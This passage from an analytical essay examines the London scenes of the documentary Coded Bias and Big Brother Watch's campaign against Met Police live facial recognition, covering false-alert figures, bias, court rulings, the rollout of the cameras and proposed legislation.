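The result supports Carlo's case about the trials in the film, when the Met was using a setting of 0.55, lower than any in Mansfield's table. This makes it more likely that the trials were biased but doesn't prove it, because the Met was using an older version of the software whose scores may not be comparable. Big Brother Watch (2023) said the test confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that police could reduce through their settings. It was right about race, but the test found little sex bias. At 0.56 the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men, and at 0.60 the small difference in how often it correctly identified women and men was not statistically significant.

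### The Met's recent figures

The Met's results are now much better. Between September 2024 and September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces and had ten false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). That is a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, about 300 times lower than the figure for the older software. The force made 962 arrests from these deployments, none because of a false alert. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 12 false alerts from more than three million faces for the calendar year 2025.

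The group's own measure has improved just as much. In May 2023, the group calculated that 85 per cent of all the Met's alerts since 2016 had been wrong. South West Londoner reported that the share in 2025 was 0.56 per cent. This implies roughly 2,000 alerts in the year, nearly all of them for the right person. Carlo's claim that the system is usually wrong was reasonable in 2018 but is no longer true.

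The threshold is part of the explanation. The Met now says that it never goes below 0.60 and typically uses 0.64, the setting at which Mansfield's test produced no false matches. A higher threshold also makes the system miss more wanted people, and at 0.64 it missed them on about one pass in five in his test.

Big Brother Watch said in 2023 that its observers had seen people trigger alerts and walk on without being stopped, and that the Met had sometimes recorded these alerts as correct. If this still happens, the new figures may leave out some errors. A correct match also doesn't necessarily mean that the person is wanted. Big Brother Watch (2025) said that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The watchlists also include people such as registered sex offenders who have to obey court conditions, so police can stop someone the system has correctly identified and find that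 they have done nothing wrong.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The group called this "disturbing". The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was "not statistically significant", according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

Ten cases is a small sample, but it is still informative. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people scanned were Black, more than twice their share of London's population, and that false alerts hit passers-by at random. Eight or more of the ten would then be Black only about once in 630 tries. Chance becomes a plausible explanation only if about half of the people scanned were Black. So the Met's answer is hard to accept if the ten are compared with the people walking past.

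Ten false alerts are too few to show whether the software is worse at recognising Black faces, or how large the racial disparity is. The watchlist could also explain the disparity. False matches mostly happen between people who look alike, so a watchlist with many Black men on it will produce more false alerts for Black men even if the software works equally well for everybody. The risk to any one person is very low. If 30 per cent of those scanned were Black, the system wrongly flagged about one in 110,000 Black passers-by and one in a million of everybody else.

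The evidence of bias is firmer for searches of stored photographs, which Carlo's group is readier to tolerate. In November 2026, police inspectors found that the algorithm for these searches was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence. The inspection did not cover live facial recognition.

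### What accuracy cannot settle

Whether scanning everybody is proportionate depends on what the police gain from it. The Met's Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, says the technology takes people wanted for rape, domestic abuse and child sexual offences off the streets. One of the Met's best examples is a man the cameras picked out at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival. The courts had wanted him for nearly ten years for harassing a woman, and the police had not found him by ordinary methods.

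On the Met's figures, police scan about 3,100 faces for each arrest. The rate was similar in a six-month pilot in Croydon with cameras on street fixtures such as lampposts, where more than 470,000 people passed and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that a trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces with only one false match, but no arrests came directly from it. The single false match makes that trial a great success by the Met's preferred measure, so the measure is a poor guide to whether the scanning was worthwhile.

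The arrest figures are better evidence, but they don't show how many of these people the police would have caught anyway, or what the same officers could have achieved with other work. Fussey and Murray criticised the original trials for having no clear plan to measure this. Even with perfect figures, people could reasonably disagree about whether one arrest justifies scanning 3,000 others. Carlo's group thinks it doesn't, because the scanning "treats millions of innocent people like suspects".

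The Met bases its case for consent on public support, which it puts at 80 to 85 per cent of Londoners. The BBC reported that the higher figure came from a survey question about finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk to themselves. Those uses are more appealing than the whole watchlist. Still, support on this scale is a serious problem for a campaign that wants a complete ban, and Rowley calls the campaigners "increasingly out of step" with the public. A motion put to the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) debate praised the technology's accuracy but accepted that many Londoners had "legitimate concerns". Tony Porter, then the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had suggested to Fussey and Murray a more demanding approach, which involved consulting MPs, councillors, businesses and residents' associations before the cameras arrived,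 as counter-terrorism police do before sensitive operations.

Neither side has much evidence about Carlo's argument from Orwell, that people behave differently when they feel watched. The Met's signs and its deletion of unmatched faces should reassure people who trust the police with the watchlist, but may not reassure someone on the way to a lawful protest, given the list of "fixated individuals" that the Met used on Remembrance Sunday. A few people covered their faces in Romford, but neither the Met's statistics nor the Essex observations include anyone who saw the announcement and stayed home. Asking people whether they avoid places where the cameras are running would test Carlo's claim better than counting false alerts.

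## How was the film received, and did it change the debate?

Probably few people saw *Coded Bias* before 2021. It competed for the main prize for American documentaries at Sundance, then toured festivals. It opened in limited release on 11 November 2020, reached "virtual cinemas" across North America a week later, and earned only $10,236. It reached a large audience when PBS broadcast it on 22 March 2021 and Netflix released it on 5 April. By then the London scenes were more than two years old, and the Met had moved from trials to operational use.

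### Reviews and awards

Critics liked the film. Rotten Tomatoes counted all 52 reviews it collected as positive, with an average rating of 7.9 out of 10. Metacritic's average was 73 out of 100, based on seven reviews. The film won best international documentary at the Calgary International Film Festival and a prize at Geneva's human rights film festival, and Kantayya won best director at the Social Impact Media Awards. The film was also nominated for an NAACP Image Award and, in 2022, for the News and Documentary Emmy for science and technology.

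The London scenes impressed some reviewers, but Carlo attracted little comment. One American critic found the scenes gripping and thought Big Brother Watch vital for holding the police to account and for telling the schoolboy why they had stopped him. Devika Girish of the *New York Times* highlighted the argument, which a campaigner also makes beside the van, that the technology would endanger people's liberties even if it worked perfectly. In *Documentary Review*, written for scholars of science and technology, Shelby (2021) named seven of the film's contributors but did not mention Carlo or London.

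Loud and Clear Reviews' *Coded Bias Film Review* describes the film as most powerful when it turns from advocates to victims, and singles out a Texan teacher whom an algorithm had rated ineffective. Carlo is an advocate, and the people police stopped in Romford appear only briefly.

The same critic made most of the common complaints, writing that the film crams too many stories into 90 minutes and occasionally feels "bloated by its broadness". The critic also found its form plain, with cutaways that seem "more absent-minded than emphatic", and thought it worked better as an introduction than as an analysis. Ashley Sosa, who gave the film two and a half stars out of five in *Video Librarian*, noted that it keeps technical detail to a minimum, which could help or frustrate viewers depending on what they already know.

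The film's lack of detail matters in the London scenes. Viewers hear that 98 per cent of matches are wrong, but the film doesn't explain thresholds or the two ways of counting errors, so they can't judge the figure.

### What can be traced to the film

Loud and Clear Reviews called the film a "rampant success" as a documentary meant to educate people and incite them to act. There is some evidence that it did educate people. Shelby recommended it for teaching, and a university in Helsinki offered a free week of online screenings in March 2021. The film also brought the Romford incidents to readers abroad through TNW's *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya* (2021), an interview on a technology news site that retold the schoolboy's stop. The interview repeated as fact that police had searched him, a detail missing from Fussey and Murray's account.

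The film's team produced an *Activist Toolkit* (2020) for people hosting screenings, and wrote that it drew heavily on the work of Big Brother Watch, the American Civil Liberties Union and Buolamwini's own group, the Algorithmic Justice League. It contains a declaration of data rights for audiences to sign, which demands a moratorium on police use of "racially biased and invasive surveillance technologies like facial recognition". In one version of the demand, the moratorium lasts until there is government oversight, and in the other, the public must decide democratically whether and how the police may use such tools. Both fall short of the outright end to live facial recognition that Carlo's group was seeking.

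The toolkit shows that Carlo's group influenced the film, but it is weak evidence that the film had an effect in Britain. The team promised to deliver the signatures to the US Congress, and most of the practical advice is about American law. Kantayya also told TNW that she wanted the United States to pause facial recognition and pass data protection laws like Europe's.

The most direct trace of the film in British politics dates from 29 October 2025, when Carlo gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Lord Alton, the chair, mentioned her campaign against live facial recognition when introducing her, and added that it had featured in a "Sundance-nominated Netflix documentary". The film was still a useful credential nearly six years after its premiere. But Alton also called her "no stranger" to the committee, and her long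 record of work on surveillance would explain the invitation without the film. She told the committee that police had scanned about three million people nationally that year, by her group's estimate, and that fewer than one scan in a thousand led to an arrest.

In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition, Microsoft said it would not sell it to the police, and Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year. In the letter that opens the toolkit, Kantayya wrote that this "massive sea change" was happening because of "the groundbreaking research of the genius women in Coded Bias".

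She was crediting the research, not her film, which was still five months from general release. The research probably contributed, since *Gender Shades* had tested software from IBM and Microsoft. But it had been public since 2018, and the companies acted during protests across America against the police killing of George Floyd. The protests explain the timing better, although the research may explain why the companies gave up facial recognition in particular. Shelby also links IBM's decision to the protests, and elsewhere in the toolkit the team partly credits Amazon's own workers for the company's pause. These decisions could not have stopped the cameras in London, because the Met's software came from NEC.

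British viewers could already have learned about Romford from the BBC, which broadcast the £90 fine in May 2019, eight months before the film showed at Sundance. Fussey and Murray published their review the same year. The film probably added the footage of the schoolboy and an international audience.

### Two court cases

The Met moved to operational use of facial recognition in early 2020, at about the time of the premiere, so the film cannot have affected that decision. British police suffered their first major legal defeat over the technology in August 2020, three months before the film's release. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, had sued South Wales Police, and the High Court had heard the case in 2019. Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment* explains that the Court of Appeal found the force had breached privacy rights because its rules put too few limits on where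 officers could use the cameras and whom they could put on a watchlist. The court objected to the rules, not the technology itself, so a police force could respond by writing better rules.

Carlo's own case began with another mistaken stop. On 23 February 2024, the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers near London Bridge doubted he was the man they wanted but questioned him anyway, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. Big Brother Watch says they held him for more than 20 minutes although he had shown several identity documents. Raising the threshold is less likely to prevent this kind of error, since brothers can look very alike.

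Thompson and Carlo issued their claim on 24 May 2024. Eleven days later the Met asked them to agree to pause the case during a "thorough and detailed" review of its policy. They refused, so the Met applied to the court, which paused the case in July. The Met published its new policy that September. It also paid Thompson a settlement. The new policy no longer let officers add people to watchlists under broad categories such as "victims" or "associates" of others on the list. Big Brother Watch counts this change as an achievement of the lawsuit. But the Met had decided on 14 March 2024 to hold a review, ten weeks before the claim, according to a footnote in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The lawsuit may have influenced the new policy's content, but it does not explain why the review began.

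The two judges heard the remaining challenge, to the new policy, on 27 and 28 January 2026 and dismissed it on 21 April. By then the claim was much narrower than the argument in the film, where Big Brother Watch says police had no legal basis. In court, Thompson and Carlo accepted that the Met had the power to use live facial recognition. They argued only that its policy gave officers enough discretion to set up cameras in almost any busy part of London.

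The judges disagreed. Their reasons appear in the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a summary for the press. The policy allows the cameras in three situations:

- at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be
- to protect major events and important sites
- where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present

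It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires authorisation by senior officers. The claimants objected that police could identify hotspots by "operational experience", which sounded like instinct. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge, to be used alongside crime data, and called the system "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch. The rules that the Court of Appeal had found missing in South Wales were now in place.

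The court gave less attention to Carlo's argument about feeling watched. She said that using the cameras at protests could have a "chilling effect", deterring people from lawful assembly and speech. The judges accepted that this could engage the rights to free expression and assembly, but noted that officers must consider the risk before each deployment and can refuse or change the plan. They did not decide how many people the cameras deter.

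The judges accepted that Carlo had experience of watching deployments, but held that she had "adopted the role of an advocate" and excluded or disregarded large parts of her statements as opinion. A court expects a campaigner to separate what she saw from what she thinks of it, even though a documentary can let her interpret what the audience is seeing. The judges also refused to rely on a professor's mathematical analysis of how much of London the policy would cover, because it concerned the reach of the cameras and not the lawfulness of the rules.

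Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the ruling leaves much undecided. Thompson and Carlo did not ask the court whether scanning so many faces is proportionate to the results. The judgment also settles very little about bias, because they did not bring a claim under the equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider discrimination. The court said that the risk of racial discrimination had been "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

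Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it. No court appears to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

### The cameras spread

Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's Commissioner, called the judgment an important victory for public safety and denied that the force had expanded its use of the technology too quickly, Issy Clarke reported for the radio station LBC. The expansion has been large. The Met used the cameras ten times in its 2016 to 2019 trials. In 2025 alone it scanned 4.2 million faces, according to Big Brother Watch, though the Met puts the figure at more than three million.

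Until recently most of these cameras were on vans. In the Croydon pilot, from October 2025 to March 2026, the Met fixed them to street furniture. The people arrested there included some wanted for rape and kidnap, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). On the Met's figures, overall crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were 21 per cent lower. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because crime may also have fallen in similar places without them.

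In June 2026 the Met announced that it would install dozens of such cameras in central London by the end of the year. The plan covers the West End, including Soho, where the Met had tested a van in December 2018. Rowley expects the cameras to be "one of the most revolutionary technological advances in policing", Foot (2026) reports in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*. Akiko Hart, the director of Liberty, told Foot that the Met should pause its use of the technology until Parliament had passed a law. The force was still going ahead in September, IBTimes UK reported in *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout Despite Calls for Regulation* (2026).

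In November 2026 the Met gave 100 officers facial recognition on handheld devices, in a trial that Privacy International (2026) says will last six months. Unlike with live facial recognition, an officer chooses one person and scans their face to identify them. An officer had already photographed the man in Romford with a handheld device in 2019. Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that people generally don't have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law, and that a scan gets round this. The group also found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of such scans in South Wales, but only 7 per cent of the population. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to officers' choices about whom to scan and how much to whom they meet on patrol.

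These developments make Carlo's forecasts look more accurate than they did in 2019, when she told Fussey and Murray that the technology would move from vans to mobile cameras. Handheld scanning is a step in that direction. In the film, her group fears live facial recognition across Britain's six million security cameras, which is still a long way off. A few dozen cameras on lampposts are a tiny fraction of that network, but they make scanning routine on some streets.

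Police argue for expansion by citing results and the need to keep up with criminals. *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), an AFP report carried by Digital Journal, quotes Rowley as saying that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals" through technology. Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, calls facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The Home Office says that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Supporters can present this as an efficient way to supervise dangerous people, but the other 79 people stopped were not arrested for a breach.

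### Public opinion and the promised law

The government says the public strongly supports the technology but wants stronger safeguards. Its evidence includes a survey of a nationally representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The survey asked how acceptable people found different uses of the technology and what worried them. Asking about each use separately is sensible, because the Met's most favourable figure came from a question about finding serious and violent criminals. The government also held a public consultation from December 2025 to February 2026, but the responses are a poorer guide to public opinion because people chose whether to take part.

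Ministers announced in July 2025 that they would legislate, and the King's Speech of May 2026 included the plan in a Police Reform Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). The government's proposals, published on 4 November 2026, would require police to show that each use was proportionate and based on intelligence, and independent testers to check the software for bias. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The biometrics commissioner supported the plan but wanted more detail on oversight, as EconoTimes reported in *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). These are still proposals, and the Met is expanding its use of facial recognition under the general laws and internal policy that the High Court accepted.

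Big Brother Watch can fairly claim some of the credit. It had campaigned for years against the lack of a specific law, and it met the policing minister to discuss the new one. After the King's Speech, the group welcomed the government "finally agreeing to our demands", though it doubted that the safeguards would be adequate. Its demands have softened since 2018, when it wanted the police to stop using live facial recognition altogether. After the judgment, Carlo said that they should reserve it for "the most serious cases".

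The government's proposal is looser than that. Officers could use the cameras when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". The West End is so crowded that officers could meet this test there on almost any day, unless the final law defines it more strictly.
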